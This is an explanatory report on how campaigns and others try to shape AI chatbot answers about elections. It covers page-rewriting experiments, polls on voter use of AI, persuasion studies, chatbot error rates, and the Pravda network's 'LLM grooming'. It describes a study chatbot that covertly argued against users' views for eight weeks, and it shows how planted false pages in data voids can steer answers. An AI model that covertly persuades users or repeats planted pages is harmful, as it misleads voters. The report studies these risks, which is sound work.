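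Adding quotations worked best. It raised the average page's visibility from 19.3%, about an equal share among five pages, to 27.2%, a relative increase of 41%. Adding statistics raised it to 25.2%, while repeating keywords, an old SEO trick, lowered it to 17.7%. The effect also depended heavily on a page's initial rank. Adding references to sources increased the fifth-ranked page's visibility by 115% but reduced the top-ranked page's by 30%.

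All of these gains were for pages the model had already received. The experiment didn't test whether a search would find the rewritten page or require the model to choose between candidates, and nobody checked whether the added statistics were true. Martinez rejects the general claim that GEO increases visibility by 40%.

*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) later tested the rewriting methods on more than 1,900 questions about shopping, books, video games, the news, general web topics and controversial debates, with less favorable results. It measured how early the model cited the page rather than how many words the model spent on it. Of 54 combinations of method and subject, only three brought a statistically significant improvement, all in shopping or video games. None of the methods worked reliably for answering questions, and none worked on the second model tested, Claude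 3.5 Haiku.

The debate questions are the closest of these to politics. On those questions, the best rewriting method moved a page up by 0.3 places on average, which could easily have been chance, and adding statistics moved it down by 0.8. Putting the unaltered page first in the material the model received moved it up by 1.5 places. So a campaign probably gains more from traditional SEO than from rewriting its pages.

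Rewriting can even make a page harder to find. Another team built a test system that searched 171,003 documents before answering. Martinez considers this study crucial because most others skip the search. When the researchers rewrote only the main text of pages, those pages appeared among the top 20 search results about 9% less often, and the system cited them about 6% less often. If a campaign replaced a plain sentence about rents with a more impressive one about "housing affordability solutions", a chatbot might not find the page when a voter asks about rents.

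Content still matters. Several experiments found that models favor pages that directly address the question, often more than pages with signs of credibility such as scientific references. That supports the advice to write out policies and answer voters' likely questions. But across all 45 studies, Martinez found no technique that reliably made pages easier to find across different chatbots and over time.

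### A test on election questions

The most relevant experiment is *VoteGEO-Bench* (Zhang and Xiao, October 2026), which used questions and archived web pages from the 2024 US presidential election and Japan's 2026 lower house election. Zhang and Xiao gave GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash a fixed set of pages for each question, then replaced one page with a rewritten version and looked at how the answer changed.

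The researchers tried 11 ways to rewrite a page. General improvements that didn't specify a party rarely helped the party they had in mind, probably because 92% of the American pages mentioned both major parties. In Japan, about a quarter of the rewrites that were supposed to sharpen an argument, but didn't say for whom, strengthened an opposing party instead. When the instructions did name the party, its presence usually increased:

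| Type of rewrite | US: Democrats' share of the words about parties | Japan: answers that name one of the smallest parties |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting level) | 54.4% | 28.6% |
| Clearer structure | +1.5 points | +4.1 points |
| Stronger argument | +1.3 points | +2.0 points |
| Added evidence | +1.1 points | +1.0 points |
| Changed style | +0.8 points | +0.2 points |

The gains for Republicans in the US followed the same overall pattern. The two best individual methods were reorganizing the page and emphasizing how one side differed from its rivals, as a contrast ad does. Quotations and statistics, which did best in the 2023 paper, were less effective.

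These effects are small. When the researchers repeated the test without rewriting anything, their measures still changed by an average of up to 1.4 points in some settings. They could detect the gains only because they ran almost 3,000 combinations of question, day and model three times each. A campaign that collects a few hundred answers would be very unlikely to detect a 1.5-point rise.

The voter's stated party affected the chatbots' answers more than rewriting the page did. On GPT-4o mini, the Democrats' share of the words was 11.6 points higher when the voter identified as a Democrat than as a Republican. The gap was about three points on the other two models. The best rewriting method added about two points for Democratic voters on each model, and it generally worked for Republicans and independents too.

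A real campaign might do better or worse than this. The researchers picked the page at random from those that mentioned the party, so it could be a newspaper article, which no campaign can rewrite. They also turned off web search, which removed the risk that the chatbot wouldn't find the rewritten page. Both choices make the job look easier than it is. But the researchers changed only one page among nine or more, and a campaign can publish dozens. The parties in a presidential election are also about the best-known subjects in American politics, and 86% of the American answers mentioned the Democrats before the researchers rewrote anything, so a candidate for a transit board has far more room to improve.

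The measures also counted unfavorable mentions, so an answer that explained at length why the Democrats' housing plan had failed would have scored well for the Democrats. Zhang and Xiao leave the tone of the answers to future research, so their experiment doesn't show whether a rewritten page leads to more recommendations.

### Japan's Communist Party

Miyazaki and Hall's study suggests that much larger effects are possible when one party's material is easy to read and its competitors' isn't. When the invented voters took left-wing positions, all five models tended to recommend the Japan Communist Party. Opposing a constitutional amendment raised the chance of a Communist recommendation by 37 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. At least two other parties were equally left-wing on that issue, and there was also a larger center-left party.

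The researchers attribute this to AI crawlers having free access to the party's website and newspaper, while major Japanese news outlets block the crawlers. The party's site was among the most cited sources. GPT-5 Mini linked to it 3,637 times, and party websites were the leading type of source in 42% of that model's answers. When asked to sort web addresses into journalism and public relations, models often classified the Communist newspaper as journalism.

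If this explanation is right, an open and detailed website can gain a party far more than a few points. This would also fit Haines's claim to Marketplace that candidates have more control over chatbots' answers than they realize. But the party didn't open its website as an experiment, and it differs from its rivals in other ways. It is more than a century old, so models may have learned to associate it with left-wing positions from their training data. Its name may also make it seem the obvious choice for a left-wing voter. Researchers could test the explanation by removing the party's pages from the search results and repeating the questions.

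American campaigns also can't easily match the Communist Party's advantages. The party has published a daily newspaper for decades, and it benefited from its competitors' silence. Visigent's plan for Minogue would imitate the party's volume of publishing, but Massachusetts has plenty of readable news coverage.

### When both candidates optimize

Most experiments change one page and leave its competitors unchanged, but a successful method won't stay secret for long in politics. Puerto and colleagues simulated what happens as a method spreads, letting one of ten competing pages use it, then two, and so on up to all ten. The early adopters gained the most. Because only one page can rank first, the average gain shrank toward zero as the others adopted the method.

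A race between two candidates works in a similar way. Suppose Minogue and Maura Healey each get half of an answer about housing, and a better page is worth two points. If only Minogue pays for one, he gets 52% and she gets 48%. If both pay, each is back at 50%, and both have paid consultants for no gain. Neither can stop alone without falling to 48%. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and campaigns know it from television advertising.

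Voters may still benefit from this spending, because two clear pages about rents give a chatbot more useful information than two slogans do. Both candidates can also gain mentions. Although a chatbot can recommend only one of them, its answer can name both, so a consultant can truthfully report a higher recommendation share to each.

Little-known candidates have the most to gain from this work, as long as their rivals aren't doing it too. In Zhang and Xiao's Japanese test, clearer structure increased how often one of the smallest parties got the most space in an answer by 1.2 percentage points from a starting level of 2.3%, an increase of about half. For the largest parties, a gain of 1.5 points was an increase of about a tenth. In a primary with a dozen candidates, a small gain could be enough to get someone mentioned who would otherwise have been left out.

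An advantage may not last long even if nobody copies it. Zhang and Xiao checked Google's results on seven days spread over the 2024 campaign. Of the pages returned for background questions about the candidates, 12.5% appeared on all seven days, compared with 0.8% for questions that compared the candidates. A good biography can therefore be useful for months, but a page meant to make one candidate look better than another may need to be replaced constantly.

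### Paying a consultant for a noisy number

Visigent's success fee of up to $200,000 makes these statistical problems expensive. Suppose a contract pays the full $200,000 if the share of answers that name the candidate rises from 40% to at least 55% in a test of 20 answers. If the consultant does nothing and the true share stays at 40%, the test will still show 55% or more about 13% of the time, so the consultant would earn about $25,000 on average.

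The odds improve if the consultant can choose when to test. With ten separate weekly tests, the chance that at least one reaches 55% is about 74%. The consultant can get such a result without cheating, by checking the dashboard every week and billing the client after a good one.

A fee also encourages consultants to target the test questions. A consultant who knows the 20 questions can write 20 pages that repeat them almost word for word. The share may then rise for those questions without changing what voters see when they ask in their own words.

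Larger tests solve part of the problem. With 170 answers and a true share of 40%, a result of 55% would almost never happen by chance, provided the answers were independent. The contract could also set one test date in advance and require questions the consultant hasn't seen. To avoid paying for changes caused by a model update or favorable news, the campaign could subtract the average change in similar races where nobody had done this kind of work. Consultants would probably collect the fee much less often under those terms.

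## How many votes could it move?

Campaigns' attempts to shape chatbot answers would probably move very few votes in a statewide race, but they could move enough to decide a small local race that voters know little about. Nobody has measured the effect in a real election, so an estimate has to combine three numbers: how many voters use AI to choose a candidate, how many of them see an answer that a campaign has changed, and how many of those vote differently because of it. Polls give a rough idea of the first number. The second depends on how much campaigns can change answers, which is usually not much for well-known candidates. Many experiments on AI persuasion are relevant to the third, but none tested what campaigns do in practice.

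### How many voters ask

In 2026 polls, the share of people who use AI for politics ranged from 4% to 44%, mostly because the pollsters asked about different things. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) has the most careful sample. AP-NORC is a partnership between The Associated Press and NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago that maintains a randomly selected panel of US adults. *Voters Aren't Comfortable With the Most Public-Facing Uses of AI In Politics* (Greenwood, 2026) describes a poll of likely voters for the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC). For Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026), the pollster Change Research surveyed registered voters. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) is the earliest of the four.

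| Poll | Dates and sample | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight | March 6–16, 1,000 adults | Ever using chatbots to get informed about politics | about 44% |
| Caucus AI | May 5–10, 1,892 registered voters | Being very or somewhat likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates | 15% |
| AAPC Foundation, via Greenwood | September 14–22, 1,568 likely voters | Using an AI tool for election information in the past month | 4% |
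| | | The same, at any time this cycle | 11% |
| | | Getting election information from an AI search summary | about 40% |
| AP-NORC | September 24–28, 2,140 adults | Having used or planning to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue | 21% |
| | | The same, to decide whom to vote for | 10% |

The figures are smaller for uses closer to an actual vote. Verasight's 44% includes people who only check a rumor with a chatbot, and the 8% or so who use one to find material to win an argument. In AP-NORC's poll, half as many people used or planned to use AI to decide whom to vote for as to learn about a candidate or issue.

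More people also say they plan to use AI for election information than say they have used it. AP-NORC combined people who had used AI with those who only intended to, while 11% of the AAPC Foundation's likely voters had already used it for election information during the campaign. Some of those who planned to use it probably did so in the last days before voting, and some never did. EconoTimes reports that one in five likely voters in the AAPC poll planned to use AI to research a race on their ballot, while Greenwood gives one in five as the share who had ever relied on AI for election information. These may be separate questions with similar results, and neither measures how many had asked AI about this election.

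The polls also sampled different groups. Many adults don't vote in midterms, and young people, who are the least likely to vote, use AI the most. In Caucus AI's poll, 21% of voters under 35 expected to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, compared with 8% of those over 65. AP-NORC's figures, which cover all adults, may therefore be somewhat too high for voters. Change Research surveyed the right population but found its respondents through online ads and text messages, which could overrepresent people who are comfortable online.

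The largest uncertainty is whether to count Google's AI overviews. Only 15% of Caucus AI's respondents expected to use a chatbot, but 62% expected to use Google Search. About four in ten of the AAPC Foundation's respondents had gotten election information from an AI search summary, and only 53% of those knew that AI had written it. So nearly a fifth of likely voters had read AI-written election information without realizing it, and they may well say "no" when a pollster asks whether they use AI to learn about candidates.

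Evertune's study for Orchestra, which NOTUS reported in August, counted questions instead of people. It estimated that people send 650,000 prompts about politics a week, mostly to ChatGPT and Google's AI. This is hard to reconcile with the polls. If about 110 million people vote in a midterm, the 4% who said they used AI for election information in a month would be 4.4 million people. Evertune's estimate comes to about 2.8 million prompts a month, which is less than one per person, although voters who go through a whole ballot with a chatbot send dozens. Evertune may have counted too few prompts or defined politics more narrowly. Some people may also have told the pollster that they used AI when they had only thought about it.

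Two other figures are less impressive than they look. Caucus AI's estimate of 16 million voters is roughly 15% of a midterm electorate, so it is probably Caucus AI's poll result converted into a number of voters. The National Conference on Citizenship, a civic nonprofit, gives a higher figure of 25%, but that is still well below the share of likely voters who had read an AI search summary.

Chatbot use is growing. AP-NORC's *State of the facts 2026* (2026) found that 11% of adults used chatbots for news, up from 6% in 2024. Pew Research Center (2026) found that searching for information was already one of the two most common uses of chatbots. Caucus AI compares this growth with the early internet, when the share of voters who looked for political information online rose from 4% in 1996 to 18% in 2000 and 29% in 2004. If chatbots follow a similar path, estimates for 2026 will be much too low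 for 2028.

All of these polls were taken before the election. By early December, no pollster seemed to have published a survey asking voters whether they had used a chatbot to decide, or whether its answer had changed their vote.

### Who asks, and how much they trust the answer

Campaigns mostly want to reach undecided voters, who seem to be the least likely to ask a chatbot. In Caucus AI's poll, 9% of voters undecided between the parties in the race for Congress expected to use one, compared with 15% of those voting for Democrats and 17% of those voting for Republicans. The undecided voters also planned to use every other source less than the decided voters did.

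Caucus AI is more hopeful about its business. It says that the likely users are disproportionately young, Black, Hispanic and Asian, groups that have been among the most persuadable in recent elections, and that 15% of voters is enough to decide a close race. Both statements may be true, but the 15% figure overstates how many votes could move unless nearly all of those voters are open to persuasion, and most had already chosen a party.

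Voters who are sure of their party may still not know whom to support for the school board. Several voters told NPR that they relied on chatbots for down-ballot races that get little news coverage. Others used them to make tables comparing candidates for governor or to check viral claims. Rikki Powers, a Baltimore Democrat, photographed his ballot before Maryland's primary and had Claude list bullet points for each candidate. He checked some of the links, then filled out his ballot on the spot. He told The New York Times that he had probably spent 20 hours on research the last time he voted and only one this time.

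Few Americans say they trust AI on politics. Only 1% of the AAPC Foundation's respondents named AI tools as their most credible source of election information. In The Center Square's *Poll* (2026), a survey of 2,585 people in early June, 57% of voters had little or no trust in AI to provide accurate and unbiased information. Verasight found that 63% of adults would be uncomfortable letting a chatbot help them choose a candidate. Only 20% of adults in AP-NORC's summer survey thought it was easy to check whether information from AI was accurate.

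These averages come mostly from people who don't ask chatbots about politics, and people who do ask trust them more. Of the voters under 35 in Caucus AI's poll, 31% considered AI at least as accurate as candidates' own information. Robert Siebelink, the California Democrat who used Claude to work through 61 candidates for governor, called it "the most informed voting that I have ever done."

In the same Change Research poll, 36% of voters said information from candidates was more accurate than answers from AI, while 14% said AI was more accurate. Another 14% considered them equal, and 36% trusted neither. Voters were also more likely to expect to visit candidates' websites (57%) than to ask a chatbot (15%). A clear page about rents on a candidate's website may therefore reach more people directly than through ChatGPT.

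### Experiments on persuasion

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) divides persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. Most experiments study only the second step, because the researchers make sure everybody receives the message. Chatbots are very persuasive under those conditions.

The best-known experiment on candidates appeared in Nature in December 2025. David Rand and his colleagues built chatbots to argue for one candidate and had voters talk to them for about six minutes, months before the 2024 presidential election. According to a summary on the website Brewminate, Trump supporters who talked to a pro-Harris chatbot moved almost four points toward her on a 100-point scale, and Harris supporters who talked to a pro-Trump chatbot moved a little more than two points toward him. In Canada and Poland the average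 shift was about ten points. Rand told Marketplace that the effects were perhaps three to four times those of a standard political ad.

A four-point shift on this scale measures a change in how strongly people support a candidate, so it doesn't mean that 4% of voters switched. If 0 means complete support for Trump and 100 complete support for Harris, a Trump supporter who moves from 10 to 14 still votes for Trump. Only people who were already near the middle would change their vote, and there may be few of them in a presidential election. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* emphasizes that even strong partisans moved, which matters more for understanding polarization than for counting votes.

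Later experiments confirmed that chatbots are persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) analyzed nearly 20,000 conversations to compare AI models with champion debaters and professional canvassers. The models moved people's views about five points more than the human experts did, according to Tadepalli's summary in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026). *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), with 19,145 participants, found that chatbots were more persuasive than standard campaign ads, though some models did better than others. According to *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), conversations with AI also have sizable effects on political behavior.

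Researchers attribute much of this to the information the models provide. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) traced the models' advantage to how much information they supplied, and Rand credits their ability to produce large amounts of it and explain it clearly.

But a voter who asks which candidate would do more about rents usually gets a few paragraphs rather than a debate. Two studies compared the effect of a conversation with that of a single message. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British participants either talked with a model about a political issue or read one persuasive message it had written. With GPT-4o, the conversation was 41% more persuasive, a difference of 2.9 percentage points, which implies that the message alone moved opinions by about seven points. Argyle and colleagues (2025) found no evidence that interaction,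 or tailoring the message to the person, was much more persuasive than a single generic message. They also found that the messages made participants more likely to say they would vote for candidates who shared the views the messages promoted.

So reading one slanted text can change an opinion, at least briefly. *Levers* followed up with participants a month later and found that between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. A voter who asks a chatbot in September may have largely forgotten the argument by November, but Powers filled out his ballot before he had time to forget it.

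The text in these experiments was written to persuade people to support one side. By contrast, a campaign that changes its housing page might get one sentence into a chatbot's answer, next to a sentence about its opponent, and the company running the chatbot tries to keep the whole answer neutral.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

A field experiment published three weeks after the midterms tested what happens when persuasion has to fit into people's ordinary use of a chatbot. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups:

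- The first group had a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally.
- The second had an ordinary chatbot.
- The third had an ordinary chatbot and then, at the end, one conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. The researchers concluded that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone to sit through an openly persuasive conversation.

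Changing a chatbot's sources is more like the covert treatment, since the voter hasn't agreed to hear one side's case. A changed answer could be more effective than the 1-point result suggests, because a voter who asks about the governor's race wants an answer, while the covert chatbot had to wait for an economic policy to come up, which may have happened rarely. But it could also be less effective, because an ordinary chatbot isn't instructed to argue as the covert one was.

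The experiment also concerned a policy rather than a candidate, and the researchers changed the chatbot's instructions, not the pages it read. In the Nature study, Rand's team also used instructions, telling the chatbot which candidate to support. None of these experiments measured votes after a campaign had altered a chatbot's sources.

A closer test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could collect real answers about a race, half from a chatbot that could find a campaign's new pages and half from one that couldn't. They could then show each voter one of these answers at random and ask who they would vote for. Detecting a small effect would require many thousands of participants, but several of the experiments above had that many.

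### From persuasion to votes

This example uses assumed inputs and is not a forecast. Suppose 1,000,000 people vote for governor and 10% of them use AI to decide, which is AP-NORC's figure for adults who had done so or planned to. Assume that 30% of those 100,000 voters see an answer changed by the challenger's work, and that a net 2% of those 30,000 switch from the governor to the challenger, after subtracting anyone the changed answer moves the other way. The net switch is 600 voters.

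Each switch changes the margin by two votes, because the governor loses one and the challenger gains one:

change in margin = 2 × voters × share using AI to decide × share seeing a changed answer × net share who switch

The margin therefore changes by 1,200 votes, or 0.12 percentage points. If the 600 voters would otherwise have stayed home or skipped the race, the margin would change by only 600 votes.

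Because the formula multiplies the inputs, modest disagreements about each one produce very different totals:

| Assumptions, for 1,000,000 voters | Use AI to decide | See a changed answer | Net switch | Voters who switch | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic example | 10% | 30% | 2% | 600 | 1,200 |
| Few voters ask, and little changes | 4% | 10% | 1% | 40 | 80 |
| Well-known candidates | 10% | 3% | 2% | 60 | 120 |
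| AI overviews count, but affect readers less | 40% | 30% | 1% | 1,200 | 2,400 |
| Many voters ask, and much changes | 21% | 50% | 5% | 5,250 | 10,500 |

The 30% in the basic example is high for a race between two well-known candidates. In the experiment on election questions, rewriting one page in a party's favor usually raised the party's presence in answers by four points or less, so the third row is probably closer to what a campaign for governor could expect from a better page. The 2% is twice the effect of the covert chatbot and about a tenth of the effect of the open conversation. That figure could easily be too high in a general election, where most voters follow their party.

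Undecided voters are easier to persuade, but there aren't many of them. Suppose 5% of the 1,000,000 are undecided, and 9% of those ask a chatbot, as in Caucus AI's poll. If 30% of those who ask see a changed answer, the challenger reaches 1,350 people. If the answer moves them from an even split to 60–40 in the challenger's favor, the challenger's margin improves by only 270 votes.

### When a statewide race is close enough

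Statewide races rarely end within 0.12 points, but some do. Al Franken won Minnesota's 2008 Senate election by 312 votes out of about 2.9 million. With that turnout, the margin would change by about 3,480 votes under the basic assumptions, enough to reverse the result, and by about 230 under the assumptions in the second row, which is not quite enough. In a race that close, other small factors, such as rain in one city, could also have decided the result. If both candidates do the same work about equally well, most of the effect cancels out.

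Effects of this size would also be impossible to detect in election results. Tadepalli argues that if AI persuasion worked as well in practice as in studies, there should be signs of it by now, since every campaign has access to the technology, and he finds none. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) also predicts that turning the ability into real influence will be harder than the experiments suggest. These arguments are evidence against shifts of several points across a state, but only weak evidence against a shift of a tenth of a point, because pre-election polls are often wrong by 20 times that much and nobody knows what the result would have been without AI persuasion.

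A campaign would find it more practical to ask what else the money could buy. Three months of Visigent's most expensive political consulting would cost $150,000, which is $250 for each voter who switches in the basic example and $2,500 in the third row. A campaign might accept the lower figure in a close race. Rewriting the website costs much less, and the campaign needs a website anyway.

### Why local races are different

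A small electorate doesn't by itself make a race easier to change. Under the basic assumptions, three people would switch in a primary with 5,000 voters, changing the margin by six votes, which is the same 0.12 points. Local races could still be easier to change because all three inputs could be much higher.

In lower-profile races, voters may be more likely to ask a chatbot, since they often can't find the information elsewhere. The campaign can also change far more of the answers, as the candidate for Denver's transit board did when chatbots barely recognized that his race existed. And voters with no party label or prior opinion to rely on may be more willing to follow the answer. The Nature study offers some support for this last point. In a smaller US experiment on legalizing psychedelics, where few people have firm loyalties, chatbots moved opinions by about 10 to 14 points, several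 times as much as in the presidential race. But those chatbots, too, were arguing for one side.

Suppose that 20% of voters in the 5,000-voter primary use AI to decide, 80% of those see a changed answer, and a net 10% of those switch candidates. Those 80 voters would change the margin by 160 votes, or 3.2 percentage points, which is more than the winning margin in many local primaries.

The 20% is the least certain of these inputs. None of the polls measured chatbot use by type of race, and voters who have never heard of the transit board may leave that part of the ballot blank without asking anyone. If only 2% ask a chatbot, the change falls to 16 votes.

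Sixteen votes can still decide an election. In 2017, two candidates for Virginia's House of Delegates tied with 11,608 votes each after a recount. Officials drew the Republican's name from a bowl, and his party kept control of the chamber by 51 seats to 49.

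## What happens when the material fed to chatbots is false?

Chatbots usually reject familiar falsehoods about elections, such as the claim that voting machines are rigged. They are more likely to repeat a false claim when few reliable pages cover the subject, as with many local candidates.

A chatbot may tell voters something false because it invented the claim, because it repeated a page that is wrong or partisan, or because someone planted pages for it to repeat. A candidate can ask a website to correct an honest mistake. But a claim the chatbot invented has no publisher to contact, and whoever planted a false page is unlikely to take it down on request.

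### Invented candidates and scandals

*Electoral Hallucinations*, by the British think tank Demos, tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Google's AI overviews, Grok and the companion app Replika on a single day before Scotland's parliamentary election in May 2026. Local Government Lawyer's *Thinktank urges Government to close regulatory gap on “unreliable” AI services* reports that 34.1% of the responses contained factual errors. The services made up a candidate, an expenses scandal and a nepotism scandal.

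Only part of that 34.1% comes from chatbots inventing things. Any factual error counted, so a wrong election date had the same weight as a made-up scandal about a politician. According to The New York Times, some answers wrongly said an incumbent was running. A chatbot could easily get that from an old page. Reliability also varied a lot between the five services, and few voters are likely to ask a companion app about candidates.

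Chatbots also made up election information for American users. In *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) analyzed more than 3,000 guides that six chatbots wrote for addresses across the country. ChatGPT listed a US Senate race in Missouri that wasn't on the ballot. Claude introduced its guide for a Wyoming address with "Here's what I can confirm" and then listed Curt Meier and Ana Cordova as the candidates for the Senate. Meier was running for reelection as state treasurer and Cordova for superintendent of public instruction. This mistake is harder to notice than a made-up candidate because a voter who looked up either name would have found a real politician.

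In 48% of cases, the chatbots failed to say which congressional district an address was in. Of the guides that did name a district, 22% gave the wrong one. A voter given the wrong district may compare two candidates she can't vote for, and nothing on the websites of the candidates in her actual district will help her.

### Repeating a wrong or partisan page

In one example of repetition, AI answers cited an opponent's campaign ad as a factual source on economic policy. Mike Gehrke of GPS Impact mentions the case in one sentence in Campaigns & Elections. He doesn't name the state, the candidates or the chatbot, or say that the ad was false. Even an accurate ad can mislead, because its makers choose facts that hurt the other candidate. When ChatGPT described the attacks on Roy Cooper's record on crime, it at least attributed them to critics, but an answer that presents an ad's content as fact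 omits that warning.

Other chatbots have picked up errors from sites with no apparent political motive. ChatGPT gave the wrong congressional district for an address in Burke County, Georgia, repeating an error on myvotega.com, which it cited. Kevin Cronin, who runs the site, told Schaul and Duncan he was surprised. "I'm just a guy with a laptop," he said. He has since corrected the page.

When a chatbot repeats an error from a source, a citation makes the error easier to trace than one the chatbot invented, but a false statement with a citation does not always come from the cited page. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) mentions a study from Washington University in St. Louis, in which the cited sources did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI overviews. A candidate who finds a false sentence about herself therefore needs to check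 that it appears in the cited source before she complains to the publisher.

### How testers count errors

Published error rates for election answers in 2026 range from 0% to 90%, largely because testers count different things.

The 90% figure comes from Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models. It asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. According to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but only about 36% contained a factual error. So in more than half of the election answers, the testers objected only to the slant or the sources. Those can be serious faults, as the case of the campaign ad shows, but people disagree about slant far more than about facts such as dates. Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics*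 reports that ChatGPT scored 91.1% for factual accuracy in the study, Gemini 75.4%, Claude 58.9% and Grok 57.1%.

The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested the major chatbots by posing as people who sympathized with conspiracy theories about elections. Lawrence Norden, a co-author of its August 2026 brief, discussed the results with Hendrix (2026) in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*. Half of the responses had an inaccuracy or a bad citation. About a third had a factual error and about a third had broken links or misleading citations, so roughly one in six had both. A claim with a broken link can still be true, and many of the broken links led to federal pages that the Trump administration had taken down.

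De la Fuente and colleagues focused on questions about how to vote. They compiled a complete answer to each question from official sources, then had analysts compare the chatbots' answers with it. They coded an answer as incomplete if its core was correct but a voter who followed it could miss a deadline or have a ballot rejected. The worst errors were more basic. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the wrong date for Election Day.

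States United used a narrower test, checking individual facts such as deadlines against official state sources. In the fall of 2025, it found errors in 6.9% of Google's responses and 8.2% of ChatGPT's. By early 2026 it found none. The test didn't count an incomplete list of candidates as an error, although ChatGPT nearly always omitted at least one candidate for governor.

Innovating for the Public Good's October test, which McQue reported, counted harmful errors separately. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), 13.9% of answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated, but 5.9% had errors that could mislead a voter, for instance into going to vote on the wrong day.

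| Test in 2026 | What counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| States United | Factual error | 0% |
| Innovating for the Public Good, via Bot Mutiny | Error that could mislead a voter | 5.9% |
| | Any wrong or outdated information | 13.9% |
| De la Fuente and colleagues, English | Wrong or outdated | 12% |
| | Wrong, outdated or incomplete | 29% |
| Brennan Center, via Hendrix | Factual error | about 33% |
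| | Factual error or bad citation | 50% |
| Demos | Factual error | 34.1% |
| Forum AI, via Bloomberg | Factual error | nearly 36% |
| | Factual error, bias or poor sources | 90% |

The tests also used different questions and chatbots, so the table can't show which tester was right. But even a fairly low error rate matters over a whole ballot. If 12% of answers are wrong or outdated and the errors are independent, a voter who asks five questions has a 47% chance of getting at least one such answer.

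For campaigns, the biggest gap in these six tests is their subject matter. Three were mainly about procedure, where claims can be checked against an official source. A false statement about a candidate's position on rents is harder to check, and nobody has published a comparable error rate for thousands of local candidates.

### Why obscure races are most exposed

Questions about obscure races often fall into data voids, topics with little reliable material online. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) notes earlier research suggesting that hostile states may target these voids to influence chatbots. The method can be simple, because a chatbot that faithfully summarizes search results will give a false answer if the search finds only false pages.

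False pages could affect a chatbot's answers more when little else has been written about a candidate. ChatGPT's answers in States United's test had about ten links on average. Suppose someone publishes five pages falsely claiming that a candidate voted to close a clinic. If she is a US senator, ChatGPT could instead link to any of thousands of news articles, several of which probably describe the real vote. If she is a county commissioner, the five pages could supply half of the links, and there may be no article that contradicts them. They might even look more relevant than accurate pages about her, because only they mention the clinic.

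People who run small sites can fill such gaps without meaning to deceive anyone. *How an obscure website became a force in America's election information machine* (Duncan and Schaul, 2026) describes the Ballot Brief, a site where AI agents compile profiles of thousands of candidates. Its founder, Ben Torres Ezrick, wanted chatbots to read it. In The Washington Post's tests, ChatGPT cited the site in 22% of its answers and Microsoft's Copilot in 75%.

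The reporters found many mistakes on the Ballot Brief. It credited Senator Jon Husted of Ohio with supporting a bill that passed before he took office, and Copilot repeated this. The Ballot Brief also merged two California candidates named Robert Garcia into one profile. Ezrick made several changes after the reporters showed him the mistakes.

An accident may have widened the gap. Faulty security settings at Ballotpedia, which has about 90 people working on its entries, blocked ChatGPT until October. Even if a candidate had filled out Ballotpedia's questionnaire, ChatGPT might not have been able to read the answers before then.

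Other evidence also points to the supply of sources as the main problem. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools in his study gave inaccurate information more often when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes an experiment in which researchers gave models summaries of relevant fact-checks along with the claims to be judged. The best setup scored 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.27 without the summaries. That is encouraging for national politics, but fact-checkers rarely cover races for county commissioner.

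### Planted pages and the Pravda network

The best-known attempts to plant material came from outside the US. In 2024 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on false stories from John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive living in Moscow. Genetic Literacy Project's *Check your sources* (2024) reports that the chatbots spread the stories 32% of the time and cited his fake local news sites as reliable. The models are long outdated, but disguising false stories as local news is still relevant because chatbots favor local news on American candidates.

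NewsGuard next looked at a much larger operation, the Pravda network, a Moscow-based group of about 150 websites that mostly copy Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. Hardly anyone seems to read them. The Decoder reported that one of the sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, concluded that the network was probably meant to influence chatbots rather than people, and called this "LLM grooming".

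NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about 15 false stories that the network had spread, and reported in March 2025 that the chatbots repeated the falsehoods in 33% of their answers. Academic researchers later tested ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2 and found that only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation. Eight percent referred to Kremlin-linked sites, usually with a warning that the source was unverified or disputed. The researchers found little evidence of successful grooming and attributed the failures to data voids.

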